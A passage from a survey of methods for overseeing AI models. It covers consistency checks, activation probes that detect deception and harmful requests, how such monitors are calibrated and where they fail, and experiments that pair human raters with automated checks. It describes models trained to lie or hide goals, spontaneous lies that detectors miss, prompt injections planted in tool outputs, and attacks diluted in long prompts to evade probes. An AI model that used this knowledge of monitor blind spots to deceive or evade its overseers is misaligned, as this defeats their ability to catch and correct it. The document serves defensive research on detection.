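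The proof used pairs of claims in which exactly one was true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". Suppose two readers (models' outputs or probes) judge 100 such pairs, one claim at a time, and both accept the false claim in 10 pairs. In 6 of those 10, both also accept the true claim. Accepting two incompatible claims is a mistake whichever one is true, so these pairs prove 6 shared errors. In the other 4, at least one reader rejected the true claim. That reader's answers are as consistent as correct ones would be, so these 4 shared errors can't be proven from consistency alone. The readers' real rate of shared false acceptance is therefore 10%, while the provable minimum, which the paper calls the consistency floor, is 6%.

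Further analysis of the same verdicts cannot raise the minimum, because two readers who accept the same single claim in a pair may both be right or both be wrong. The maximum is too high to be very useful. If the readers accept at least one claim in common in 80 of the 100 pairs, the verdicts alone are compatible with anything from 6 to 80 shared errors.

Using probes to read the models' activations, instead of relying on their outputs, reduced shared errors. The researchers first corrected for the models' tendency to say "Yes" by making outputs and probes accept equally many claims. After this correction, two outputs accepted the same false claim 13.3% of the time, and two probes did so 9.1% of the time. The joint-error formula given earlier splits each figure into two parts.

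| | Outputs | Probes |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap if errors were independent | 9.3% | 5.4% |
| Extra overlap from correlation | 4.0% | 3.7% |
| Total shared false acceptance | 13.3% | 9.1% |

Almost all of the improvement came from greater accuracy. The probes' errors were no more independent than the outputs' errors, with correlations of 0.28 and 0.25 respectively. The probes had an advantage in accuracy because, unlike the outputs, they were trained on labeled claims.

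Pairing models from different families helped little. With one type of probe, correlation fell from 0.36 within families to 0.26 across them, and shared false acceptance fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, shared false acceptance rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The rate of shared false acceptance for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a developer would learn far more by measuring a particular pair than by checking which companies made the models.

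Tan and colleagues' results look more favorable to mixing families. A Llama model repeated a Qwen model's error on only 9.6% of the questions where the Qwen model made the same error every time. But their models wrote their own answers, which can be wrong in many ways, while two models that both misjudge a true-or-false claim necessarily make the same mistake. When Tan and colleagues tried to detect repeated errors, the second model's size mattered more than its family. A probe on the original model had an AUROC of 0.825. Adding a probe on a small second model raised this to 0.836 if the model came from the same family and 0.845 if it didn't. With large second models, the corresponding figures were 0.869 and 0.879.

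### How training hides the evidence

A consistent falsehood passes every check described so far. A model that always accepts "larger" and rejects "smaller" never contradicts itself, even when "larger" is wrong, and asking it again produces the same answer. Training for consistency can therefore remove the contradictions that expose errors without correcting the errors.

Gorbett and colleagues showed the effect by training some probes on only one claim from each pair and others on both claims. Training on both encourages opposite answers to opposite claims. The table gives the results for one type of probe. They include errors revealed by contradictory answers, errors where both readers chose only the false claim, and a remainder where one reader gave contradictory answers and the other did not.

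| Dataset | Shared errors proved, trained on one claim → both | Shared errors fully consistent, trained on one claim → both |
|---|---|---|
| Simple factual statements | 98% → 48% | 0% → 18% |
| Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 62% → 37% | 12% → 25% |
| Whether one text implies another | 60% → 39% | 16% → 23% |
| Movie reviews | 59% → 37% | 17% → 30% |

The table gives shares of the remaining errors, so it does not show whether training on both claims also changed the number of errors. With the other type of probe, the provable share fell on three datasets, from 20% to 5% in the worst case, and rose slightly on movie reviews. If contradictions disappeared after such training, a developer could not tell from that alone whether the model had become more accurate.

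The probes' confidence can help find some of the errors that contradictions miss. Gorbett and colleagues took the claims that two probes both accepted and ranked them by how unsure the less confident probe was. About 23% of the most doubtful tenth were false, compared with 10% of all the accepted claims. A rater who reviewed only that tenth would find more than twice as many shared errors as one who reviewed a random tenth, but would miss those on which both probes were confident.

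### Choices that need a person

People have to choose the constraints, and some are much more useful than others. Paleka and colleagues' negation rule is easier to state than their rule about conditional probabilities, but it was a far worse guide to accuracy. Other rules depend on knowledge of a field or on values. Rotating a chessboard is harmless only if there are no pawns and no castling, and the rule that a worse criminal record should never help a suspect get bail is a legal judgment. With CCS, someone has to determine which of the probe's answers means true, because the loss is almost the same if the probe swaps true and false. With ICM, Wen and colleagues expect people to write the principles that a model should follow and to check that it interprets them as intended.

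Someone also has to check that the paired claims conflict. If 3 of the 6 double acceptances in the earlier example came from pairs whose claims were both true, the readers would have been right to accept them, and the test would prove only 3 errors. Some of Gorbett and colleagues' pairs label a movie review as positive and as negative, although a mixed review could fit both. When a program writes the pairs, more of them may be faulty. Fluri and colleagues had GPT-4 reword their forecasting questions and then removed bad versions by hand, while Paleka and colleagues used another language model to reject flawed sets of questions. Raters can often do this check even when they can't work out the answers. A person can see that "larger" and "smaller" conflict without knowing either quantity, though they may need some care to notice that the two might be equal.

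Once a check has found a real contradiction, a person may have to decide which answer is wrong. In the chess game, following the moves to checkmate would show that the engine's first rating was wrong. The bail decisions are harder. The model may have been wrong to refuse bail on the original record, wrong to grant it on the worse one, or both, and deciding which requires a view of what the law demands. With a forecast for 2040, a rater may find a flaw in the reasoning behind one answer, but otherwise it is safest to rely on neither.

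## Tests of probes that read a model's internal activity

Unlike a consistency check, which needs at least two answers to compare, a probe can evaluate a single answer because it reads the activations the model computed while producing that answer. But training a probe requires labeled examples of what it should detect, and good examples of deception are scarce.

### How to build a probe

To detect lies, for example, a developer first collects responses and labels each one honest or deceptive. The developer then runs them through the model and records the activations at one layer, often near the middle of the dozens that process the text in turn. Each token produces a list of several thousand numbers. The simplest method averages these lists over the whole response to get a single list, *h*.

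Training then finds a weight for each activation, which together form the direction *w*, and an offset *b*. The probe's score is

score = σ(w·h + b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ maps the weighted total w·h + b to a value between 0 and 1, so 2 becomes 0.88, 0 becomes 0.5 and −2 becomes 0.12. In *Beyond Linear Probes*, Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025) build on this formula to detect harmful requests.

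The last step is to set a threshold on separate data, because the weights fit the training examples better than new ones. For a false-alarm rate of 1%, the developer scores honest responses not used in training and picks the score that only 1% of them exceed. The developer then keeps that threshold fixed and scores a third set of examples to estimate the error rates in use.

There are two common ways to find *w*. One takes the average activations of the deceptive responses and subtracts those of the honest ones. The other, logistic regression, adjusts *w* and *b* to minimize

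loss = −(1/n) Σ [y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)],

where *y* is 1 for a lie and 0 for an honest response, and *p* is the probe's score. This loss punishes confident mistakes most.

The two methods can give very different probes. In a model with two activations, for example, lying might raise the first by one standard deviation and not change the second, while both also vary with the topic and have a correlation of 0.9. The difference between the means uses only the first activation and reaches an AUROC of 0.76 if the values are normally distributed. With enough examples, logistic regression learns to subtract 0.9 times the second activation from the first, which cancels most of the topic's influence and raises the AUROC to 0.95.

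Building a probe from the difference between mean activations takes far less data than logistic regression. One probe from 2024 used only the question "Are you a helpful AI?" and the difference between the activations for "yes" and "no". In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues tested this probe on falsehoods that models produced while playing a role. It had an AUROC of 0.55, and a similar probe built from one question about deception had 0.20. Most of the probes trained by logistic regression scored between 0.86 and 0.94, but they also had many more training examples, so the comparison doesn't show how much the fitting method mattered.

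### Deception probes on harder lies

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained a deception probe on simple facts that followed an instruction to be either honest or deceptive. Its reported detection rates of 95% to 99% depended heavily on the threshold. Cooney, Africa and Irving repeated the work at the UK's AI Security Institute in *Did you lie?* (2026). They found that the released code had set the threshold so that 1% of individual tokens in ordinary chat exceeded it, instead of 1% of whole responses. Correcting the threshold reduced detection on one set of role-play lies from 96% to 73.2%.

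Cooney and colleagues also cite Liars' Bench, a 2025 benchmark that includes both lies a model is prompted to tell and lies it has learned in training. This kind of probe performed close to chance in many of the benchmark's settings. Cooney and colleagues then built their own tests of both kinds of lie. They prompted 31 open models to lie about trivia that the models had answered correctly under a neutral prompt, and they trained 13 models to hide something. One of the trained models treats every user as a woman and uses feminine word forms when it translates the user's sentences into French, but when asked, it says it doesn't know the user's gender.

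The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the detection rate and the share of honest responses that the detector passes. Guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted → trained lies | AUROC, prompted → trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' design | 0.85 → 0.52 | 0.91 → 0.75 |
| Probe on the answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.81 → 0.65 | 0.87 → 0.75 |
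| Classifier on answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 → 0.50 | 0.93 → 0.62 |

On the trained lies, the first design still ranked responses better than chance, but its threshold, set on ordinary chat, was nearly useless. A language model that read the lying models' written reasoning did best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. The comparison favors this method because Cooney and colleagues kept only lies that the written reasoning revealed.

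To find out why the probes failed, they also gave an ordinary model written instructions to hide the user's gender. The "Did you lie?" probe recovered to 0.85, so the training itself had probably made the lies harder for that probe to detect. The 2025 design stayed at 0.5 even with written instructions, which suggests it had never learned to recognize this kind of lie.

Lies that a model tells without being instructed to are even harder to detect. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* and a follow-up, *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), use a set of conversations in which a model sometimes deceives a customer. The follow-up reports AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.98 for detectors on a small and a large Llama model, but those figures combine instructed and spontaneous lies. At the threshold in use, the detectors caught only 9% of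 the spontaneous lies on the small model and 2% on the large one. Only 122 of the large model's 2,928 deceptive responses were spontaneous, so missing nearly all of them lowers the overall detection rate by only about four percentage points. The missed lies were subtle, and the paper does not take them as strong evidence that the detector is broken. However, raters overseeing a model most need help with subtle, spontaneous lies.

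The best results so far come from *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), which trained larger probes on 163,016 conversations of 28 kinds. Its most powerful probe is a small neural network that reads six layers and many tokens at once. In one test, agents worked on an ordinary task, and in some runs they also followed secret instructions to do something else. After each step, the researchers inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No". The probe's AUROC was 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best language model that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning. The gain is small, but the probe costs orders of magnitude less to run.

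A second test shows more clearly what a probe can add. Two models denied having a certain hidden goal. One was telling the truth and the other was lying. The conversations had the same structure, so a reader could not have told from the denial which model was lying. The probe flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues got these strong results in the kind of setting where Cooney and colleagues' probes had done poorly, probably because the training data was broader and the larger probe reads more of the model. However, their training conversations are still largely artificial, and only 5.5% contain any written reasoning, which today's agents produce constantly.

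### Why true examples of deception are scarce

All of these scores depend on knowing which responses were deceptive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers do not yet have the examples they need. They are concerned with strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief in order to achieve something. A poker player does this when bluffing. A stick insect misleads predators without any plan, and a dog may whine at the door because whining has got it into the garden before. The "sleeper agent" described earlier, which writes flawed code when a trigger appears, may also be repeating a learned behavior rather than trying to create a false belief.

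Smith and colleagues describe two further ambiguities. A model told to play a dishonest character may just be following instructions, not trying to fool anyone. A prompt can also change what a model treats as true, so that its false statement is sincere. Telling these cases apart takes experiments that vary the situation. One could test whether the dog keeps whining when its owner is plainly skeptical. Researchers can likewise change what a model's prompt says about the user's knowledge and see whether the false statement changes too.

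One workaround is to look for statements the model believes are false, regardless of its motives. Hollinsworth and colleagues do this, mostly with conversations where the model contradicts an earlier fact, such as a tool's output, so they can label the statements from the text. But a careful rater could catch many of these lies by rereading the conversation, so the probe still has to generalize to lies that people can't check.

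Another workaround is to train a model to lie, as Cooney and colleagues did. They examined seven earlier families of such models and found limited evidence that any of them held the beliefs they were supposedly hiding. To prove that a model is lying, researchers also need another way to detect the lie, such as reading the model's reasoning. Tests therefore include only lies that another method can catch, so they may overstate how well detectors would work on a model that leaves no such evidence.

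### From a good ranking to a usable alarm

Even with reliable labels, a probe that ranks examples well can work poorly as an alarm. Gao tested this in October 2026 with an agent that uses tools such as a Slack workspace. In each case, an attacker had planted an instruction in a tool's output, and the monitor had to predict, before the agent's next action, whether the agent would follow the instruction. The agent tried each case ten times. A case counted as a false alarm if any of its safe attempts set off the monitor, and as caught if any of its unsafe attempts did.

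One probe averaged the activations over the agent's whole request and ranked single attempts with an AUROC of 0.922. At the threshold set in advance for a 5% false-alarm rate, it caught none of the 38 unsafe cases. Before running the test, Gao had named as the main probe a different one that read only the last token. That probe caught two of the 38 and raised no false alarms in 75 cases.

At the 10% setting, the main probe caught 20 of the 38, but its false-alarm rate was 18.7%. If the test cases had resembled the ones used to set the threshold, there would have been about a 0.2% chance of so many false alarms. A text-only monitor, which included forecasts from a larger language model, did about as well, catching 2 and 22 of the 38 at the two settings.

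Part of the gap comes from counting. An AUROC for single attempts ignores how many chances a case has to set off an alarm. If each of *n* independent attempts has a false-alarm rate *p*, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each safe attempt at a task has a 5% chance of setting off a false alarm, ten independent attempts have a 40% chance of setting off at least one. The same holds for an agent that takes ten steps, if an alarm at any step interrupts it. Attempts at one task are rarely independent, so the true figure could be as low as 5%, if the same tasks set off the alarm on every attempt, or as high as 50%, if no task sets it off more than once. To keep the rate for a whole task at 5% with ten independent attempts, the rate for each attempt would have to be about 0.5%, and the stricter threshold would miss more unsafe attempts.

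Setting a reliable threshold also takes a minimum number of safe cases. Suppose a developer uses the highest score among *m* independent safe cases. The true false-alarm rate will exceed 5% only if all *m* scores happened to fall within the lowest 95% of the scores that safe cases produce, which has a probability of 0.95ᵐ. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than 5%, the developer needs

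0.95ᵐ ≤ 0.05, so m ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4,

or at least 59 cases. A limit of 1% would take 299. Repeated attempts at one task do not count separately. In a test with an agent that operates a web browser, Gao had only 23 independent safe tasks for setting thresholds. Although the probe's AUROC was 0.874, Gao set no threshold at all, because even a 10% limit requires 29.

Gao's other two tests were more favorable to probes. In the test of identifying high-stakes requests, adding activations to a text monitor raised the detection rate from 38% to 64% at the 5% setting. In the test of predicting whether a model would refuse a request, detection rose from 61% to 72%. In an exploratory analysis, Gao also trained a probe specifically for low false-alarm rates. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% setting it caught more refusals (81% instead of 78%) with fewer false alarms, so the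 probe with the higher AUROC was the worse choice at that setting.

The agent experiment used one small model and one type of attack, and it produced 38 unsafe cases, short of Gao's planned minimum of 40. It shows that an alarm can be useless despite a high AUROC, but not how often this happens.

### Probes in production

Google's January 2026 work on Gemini shows the same problem with very long prompts. A 100-token attack in a 900,000-token prompt hardly changes the score of a probe that averages over all tokens, because the attack is only 1/9,000 of the average. Kramár and colleagues therefore designed a probe that computes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and keeps the highest result. The table compares it with the simple probe and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model that received the prompt and instructions for judging it.

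| | Simple averaging probe | Windowed probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short requests flagged | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attack requests missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attack requests in very long prompts missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over several messages missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
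| Attacks disguised in a story missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

Keeping the highest score can cause false alarms, because a long harmless prompt has many chances to produce a high one. A related probe that kept the highest-scoring tokens missed none of the long attacks but flagged 44% of long harmless prompts. People have to judge how serious each kind of error is, because a probe cannot. Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds with a formula that counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

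The probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language models, so almost all the expense of the cascades described earlier comes from the doubtful cases sent to a language model. The saving therefore depends on how few cases the probe passes on. One cascade that used Gemini 2.5 Flash cost about one-fiftieth as much as Flash alone.

Oldfield and colleagues built a cascade within a single probe. The probe first computes the ordinary score σ(w·h + b) and stops if the score is near 0 or 1. Otherwise it adds terms for how pairs of activations occur together, then terms for larger combinations, until the score is clear or the terms run out. The cascade performed about as well as a probe that computes every term for every request, and it used little more computation than a simple probe.

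*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, a November 2026 paper from the AI company Reflection AI, describes a probe that scores every token as the company's model Beam works. The company set the threshold so that no more than 5% of harmless sessions in a calibration set would raise an alarm. At that setting, the probe detected 93.1% of harmful passages in new sessions, compared with 72.7% for the language model Kimi K3 reading the text. The probe also flagged 5.4% of harmless sessions, which came largely from security work. Among 3,217 harmless coding sessions, it flagged 0.56%, while the language models it was compared with flagged at most 0.09%. The language models were also better at judging single requests when the false-alarm rate had to stay low.

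Running the probe on an extra graphics processor, beside the four that served the model, reduced the model's output by 0.6%. Sharing the existing processors reduced it by 4.8% and increased the wait for the first word of a response from 288 to 385 milliseconds. The company also replayed attacks that an outside firm had developed against Beam. The share of attacks that succeeded without an alarm fell from 8.27% to 0.56%, but the probe still missed at least one successful attack for 16 of 88 types of harmful behavior. The attackers had no feedback from the probe, and someone who could test attacks against it might find more that it misses.

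People contribute to these systems mainly before deployment. Cybersecurity experts selected and labeled Google's short attack prompts and the harmless ones that resemble them. At the measured rate, a deployed probe would give reviewers about 5,600 false alerts per million harmless coding sessions. Scoring every token can shorten each review. In one session, a user described destroying billing records as a routine step in closing down a system, and the probe flagged both the request and the command that would overwrite the records. A reviewer could go straight to that command and see what it does, without reading the rest of the session or trusting the score.

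Operators also have to decide whether an alarm should wait for a reviewer or stop the response automatically. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes open-source software that supports both options. A probe can run alongside the model and only record its results, or it can hold up each token and stop the response. If it holds up tokens, the operator must also choose whether the response continues or stops when the probe takes too long.

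### Shortcuts and changes in the model

A probe learns whatever separates its two sets of training examples, which may not be the property the developer intended. Von Klinski and colleagues collected 8,916 responses from models speaking either as themselves or as characters with false beliefs, such as a medieval physician or a flat-earther. A probe could do well by detecting the instruction to play a character, so the researchers also placed the true and false answers after the same instruction. The AUROC of a version of the "Did you lie?" probe fell from 0.90 to 0.33, meaning it usually rated the true answer as more deceptive. A probe trained on pairs of true and false replies to the same prompt stayed at 0.90.

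A second test identified one of the shortcuts. The model was told to put its answer to a sum in square brackets. The correct answer appeared in round brackets and the wrong one in square brackets, so only the wrong answer followed the instruction. All but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.5, and most scored below 0.2. They had apparently learned to detect whether an answer followed instructions, because honest answers in their training data usually did. The exception was a probe that gave mostly reversed results on other tests.

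Von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe on data that included examples where the instructions required a wrong answer. It scored 0.976 on the characters' answers and passed all three tests for shortcuts. However, on another model, the "Did you lie?" probe passed the same tests but scored only 0.17 on the characters' answers, so it must have relied on a shortcut that the tests did not cover.

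The choice of training prompts affects a probe's performance more than most technical choices do. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) analyzed 2,000 deception probes and attributed 70.6% of the variation in their performance to the instructions used to produce the examples. The best single probe raised AUROC by 0.032 over the standard probe, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception raised it by 0.108. The larger figure is an upper bound, because the researchers matched probes to types after seeing the results. A developer who knows which types of deception to expect can still get closer to it than one who needs a single probe for all of them.

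A probe can also go out of date when the model changes. The smallest changes are in how a company runs the model, such as how many requests it processes together and how it rounds numbers. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, found that such changes altered only 0.076% of verdicts when the probe read the same prompt. When a change in rounding led the model to write different words, 12.9% of verdicts changed, mostly because the probe was reading different text.

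There is less evidence about updates to the model itself. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* retrained a detector on the updated model's activations and found no meaningful difference from the old detector. But Cooney and colleagues fitted a separate probe to each model they had trained to lie, and those probes still did badly. Refitting a probe may therefore be unnecessary after some updates and insufficient after others. A developer can test this by running the probe on known cases after each update, provided those cases resemble the failures the developer is worried about.

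### Inherited label errors

A probe also inherits mistakes in its labels, and the effect depends on whether the mistakes are random. Suppose raters mislabel a share *e* of all examples, regardless of content. If an output with activations *h* has a probability P(bad | h) of being bad, raters will call it bad with probability

P(called bad | h) = e + (1 − 2e) · P(bad | h).

As long as *e* is below one half, this rises whenever P(bad | h) rises. With enough data, a probe trained on the noisy labels would therefore rank outputs in the same order as one trained on correct labels, and it could be more accurate than the raters whose labels it was trained on.

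Raters' mistakes do not cancel out when they follow a pattern. Suppose 1,000 outputs contain false claims, 700 clumsy and 300 fluent, and raters catch every clumsy one but accept every fluent one. A probe that learns these verdicts perfectly will catch only the 700 that the raters already caught, so pairing it with them adds nothing. If the same raters also label the test data, the probe's measured detection rate will be 100%, although its true rate is 70%. Such a probe has learned what raters believe, much like the human simulator described earlier. None of the experiments above trained a probe on raters' verdicts and then tested it on errors that raters had missed, so the strength of this effect in practice is unknown.

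Replacing raters with a language model changes the source of labeling errors but does not eliminate them. Reflection AI trained its probe entirely on labels from a language model that worked through a series of questions about each passage. When different lines of questioning led to different verdicts, the passage got no label and was left out of both training and testing. This removes doubtful labels, but the 93.1% detection rate therefore excludes the cases where attack and defense were hardest to tell apart. Hollinsworth and colleagues estimate that only 0.74% of their labels are wrong, but they checked the labels against another language model, Claude Fable 5, so the estimate would miss any mistake that both models made.

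Wrong labels can also make a good probe look bad. Cooney and colleagues had a language model recheck the labels in part of Liars' Bench. The model's labels differed from the originals for 34% of the answers labeled as lies and 13% of those labeled honest. If the model was right every time, a perfect lie detector would score a balanced accuracy of only about 0.77 against the original labels.

The safest labels for testing a probe come from facts that don't depend on anyone's judgment of the output, such as a hidden goal that researchers trained into a model or a program's result on a hidden test. A developer who has only raters' verdicts can set aside a sample for experts with more time and better evidence to review, then measure how often the probe catches what the ordinary raters missed.

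## Experiments that put people and checks together

A check that catches what raters miss is useful only if some procedure uses its results and the raters' judgments to make better decisions. Researchers have tried many procedures, which differ mainly in what the rater sees. In some, raters judge an item without help, and a program then combines their judgment with the check's result or chooses between the two. In others, raters see the check's result before they decide, or see only the evidence it collected.

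Two of the experiments deal directly with overseeing language models. Both paired people with an AI rater, a language model that answers the same question as the person and gives its reasons in words. People can follow those reasons but cannot follow how a probe reaches its result, so the findings apply to non-perceptual checks only by analogy. Experiments on deepfakes and lie detection are more directly relevant to such checks, because their machines read signals that people do not notice.

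### Judging separately

Jain and colleagues gave people and an AI rater the same 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini and asked which were accurate. The AI split each sentence into claims, searched the web and reached a verdict, and it was right 87.7% of the time. Individual crowd workers were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote of five or six of them 80.6%. On the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, its accuracy fell to 60.5%, but the majority vote still reached 71.3%. Sending those sentences to people and keeping the AI's verdict on the rest gave 89.3%. The gain from any such routing rule is

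gain = share of items sent to people × (people's accuracy − machine's accuracy on those items),

which here is (280/1,918) × (71.3 − 60.5), or about 1.6 percentage points. Jain and colleagues picked the confidence cutoff on the same sentences they used to measure the gain, which slightly flatters the result, but a range of other cutoffs also beat the AI alone.

Xu and colleagues found much less benefit in a broader test. They took 1,886 items from nine public collections, including expert-level science questions, long reading passages and conversations in which one person might be deceiving another. They used GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, as the AI rater. On the 952 items they kept for the final test, the AI scored 68.9%, a majority vote of people 49.9% and the best routing rule 69.3%. The rule's gain over the AI alone was 0.4 points, or about four items, which could be due to chance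 in an experiment this small.

People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the items, so even perfect routing could not have done better than about 78%. The AI's confidence also failed to identify those items, because it was about as high on wrong answers as on right ones. On the three collections about deception, confidence had an AUROC of about 0.50. The items with the lowest confidence were hard for both people, who got 28.4% of them right, and the AI, which got 37.7%. Jain and colleagues' routing worked because the sentences that confused their AI confused people much less.

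Deception still looked like a promising area for pairing. In one collection, people noticed manipulative behavior while the AI detected technical threats. In another, people recognized signs of everyday fraud while the AI found sabotage hidden in routine operations. But there was no way to know in advance whether to believe the people or the AI. Xu and colleagues suggest looking for signals other than stated confidence, such as probes that detect when a model is confidently wrong. A probe used this way would determine only whether a person or the AI judges the item.

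Routing uses one judgment for each item, but a program can also average several. *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos* (Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian, 2026) compared 200 people with 95 automated detectors on two sets of 1,000 videos. The first set, DF40, came from YouTube and mostly showed well-lit faces looking at the camera. For the second, CharadesDF, volunteers filmed themselves at home doing things like drinking coffee or opening a closet, and the researchers swapped faces in copies of the videos. About six people judged each video without seeing the detectors' scores.

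| | DF40 (YouTube videos) | CharadesDF (home videos) |
|---|---|---|
| One person, on average | 74.3% | 78.4% |
| One detector, on average | 61.0% | 53.7% |
| People combined | 89.0% | 92.8% |
| Detectors combined | 86.9% | 60.7% |
| Both groups combined | 94.1% | 92.4% |

On the YouTube videos, people and the detectors were about equally accurate, and combining them added five points to the people's score. On the home videos, the detectors provided little useful information, yet the combination did about as well as people alone. This is surprising because the detectors' combined score counted for half, but it apparently happened because their wrong scores were mild. They were on the wrong side of the midpoint for 39.3% of the home videos but far from the truth (by more than 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1) for only 0.9%, so people's stronger opinions usually decided the result.

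Postiglione and colleagues also report that no video produced such a large error in both groups, and conclude that people's and detectors' errors are independent. There were too few large errors to support this. On the YouTube videos, people made 19 and the detectors made one, so independent errors would overlap on 0.02 videos on average, and even fairly strongly correlated errors would probably not overlap. The kinds of mistakes are better evidence, since people's large errors were mostly fakes that they took for real, while all of the detectors' were real videos that they flagged as fake.

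Averaging has also worked in medicine. According to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, mixed groups of people and AI models outperformed groups of only people or only models on more than 2,100 written cases, because people and models made different errors.

### Seeing the verdict

Most experiments show people the machine's verdict and let them make the final decision. The results vary widely, as the table shows.

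| Task | People alone | Machine alone | People who saw the machine's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing deepfake videos | 66% | 65% | 73% |
| Recognizing lies, with freedom to overrule | 50% | 69% | 51% |
| Recognizing lies, with limited adjustments | 50% | 69% | 67% |
| Recognizing fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The first row comes from *Deepfake detection by human crowds, machines, and machine-informed crowds* (2022), which covers two online experiments with 15,016 participants. *Diverse Misinformation* (2022) gives the accuracy figures. Participants first guessed on their own, then saw the model's estimate of how likely the video was to be fake, and could change their answer. People and the model were about equally accurate but made different mistakes. People who saw the model's estimate were more accurate than either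 alone, but wrong estimates often made them less accurate. Participants also knew they were looking for fakes. *Diverse Misinformation* reports that people who had not been warned were right only 51% of the time, and nobody knows how much a model's estimate would help them.

The rows on lies come from Kleinberg and Verschuere's *How human judgment impairs automated deception detection performance* (2020). They collected 1,640 short descriptions of plans for the coming week, some of them invented, and trained a program on how often each text used words from 93 categories, which no reader would count. Other participants then judged 325 new descriptions on a slider that started at the program's score. When they could move the slider freely, they did no better than chance. They corrected 51 of the program's wrong verdicts but reversed 114 right ones. The program had caught 76% of the lies, but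 only 25% were still classified as lies after people adjusted its scores.

Kleinberg and Verschuere blame truth bias, the tendency to assume that others are honest. When they let people move the slider by only 10 points out of 100, most of the loss in accuracy disappeared, but the result was still no better than the program's. Sending people only the descriptions that the program was unsure about would not have helped either. There were 180 of these out of 325, with scores between 40 and 60. The program was right on 62% of them, while unaided people were right on 53%, so sending them to people would have lowered overall accuracy by (180/325) × (62 − 53), or about five percentage points.

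Those participants did not know how reliable the program was. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) told people the accuracy of a lie detector, which the researchers simulated so they could choose how good it was. The better version was right 89% of the time and had an AUROC of 0.90. People who saw its scores reached an AUROC of only 0.76. They moved its score an average of 17 points out of 100 toward "true" when it called a statement a lie, but only three points toward "lie" when it called a statement true.

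People also moved further from the detector's accusations when it was more confident. Part of the reason is that an extreme score leaves more room to move back toward the middle. But their corrections did not grow in the same way when the detector was confident that a statement was true. Loconte and colleagues offer several explanations, including truth bias, the social consequences of calling someone a liar and people's overconfidence in their own skill. Calling a chatbot dishonest has few social consequences, so raters might be more willing to accept a probe's accusations. The experiment also lasted only about 20 minutes, whereas professional fraud analysts work with risk scores every day.

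When an AI rater explained itself, people made the opposite mistake and relied on it too much. Jain and colleagues gave nine groups different parts of the AI's output for the low-confidence sentences, while a tenth group worked unaided. When the AI's verdict was right, people who saw its evidence, reasoning and verdict were right 86% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the unaided group. When the verdict was wrong, they did significantly worse than the unaided group, which canceled the benefit. The AI was right on only 60.5% of these sentences, so a drop of about 23 points where it was wrong would be enough to cancel a gain of 15 points where it was right.

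People still over-relied on the AI even though the display warned that it could be mistaken and some versions showed its low confidence. The drop in accuracy was statistically clear when the AI's verdict came with either a confidence score or the evidence and reasoning, but not when the verdict appeared alone. Checking a claim takes effort, and a plausible explanation lets a rater stop early. Routing makes this worse because it selects the items on which the machine is least reliable.

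Xu and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they showed people the AI's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. Accuracy on the low-confidence items rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's 37.7%. Most of the improvement came from people adopting the AI's correct answers. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the AI was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. People also tended to settle on the first suggestion even when the second was correct.

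### Seeing only the evidence

Jain and colleagues showed one group of raters the AI's search results and the passages it had selected, but not its reasoning or verdict. These raters were right on 79.3% of the sentences the AI had judged correctly, compared with 71.3% for unaided raters, and on 64.0% of those it had misjudged, compared with 61.5%. This was the only display that improved accuracy when the AI was right without reducing it when the AI was wrong. A good source can still help a rater even if the AI has misread it. Search results alone made no difference, so the benefit seems to come from having the relevant passages picked out.

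Jain and colleagues then collected more judgments with this display. A majority vote reached 84.5% on the 280 sentences, which raised accuracy on the full set to 91.3%, compared with 89.3% for routing to unaided raters. Some of this gain may come from practice, because the 89.3% comes from the first round of the study and people who had taken part earlier could return for the later round. In a third round, routing to more experienced but unaided raters gave 90.3%, even though fewer people judged each sentence. Comparing the ten groups is a fairer test because they worked at the same time, and the evidence made a significant difference in that comparison.

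By the third round, unaided raters' accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Showing raters the evidence no longer helped, and showing them the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate than working alone. Jain and colleagues did not test why. Experienced raters had probably learned to find good sources themselves, so the selected passages helped them less. The AI's verdicts on these sentences had not improved, so raters who followed them were now replacing their own judgment with a less accurate one. A developer who tests a display on new raters may therefore keep using it after it starts to lower accuracy.

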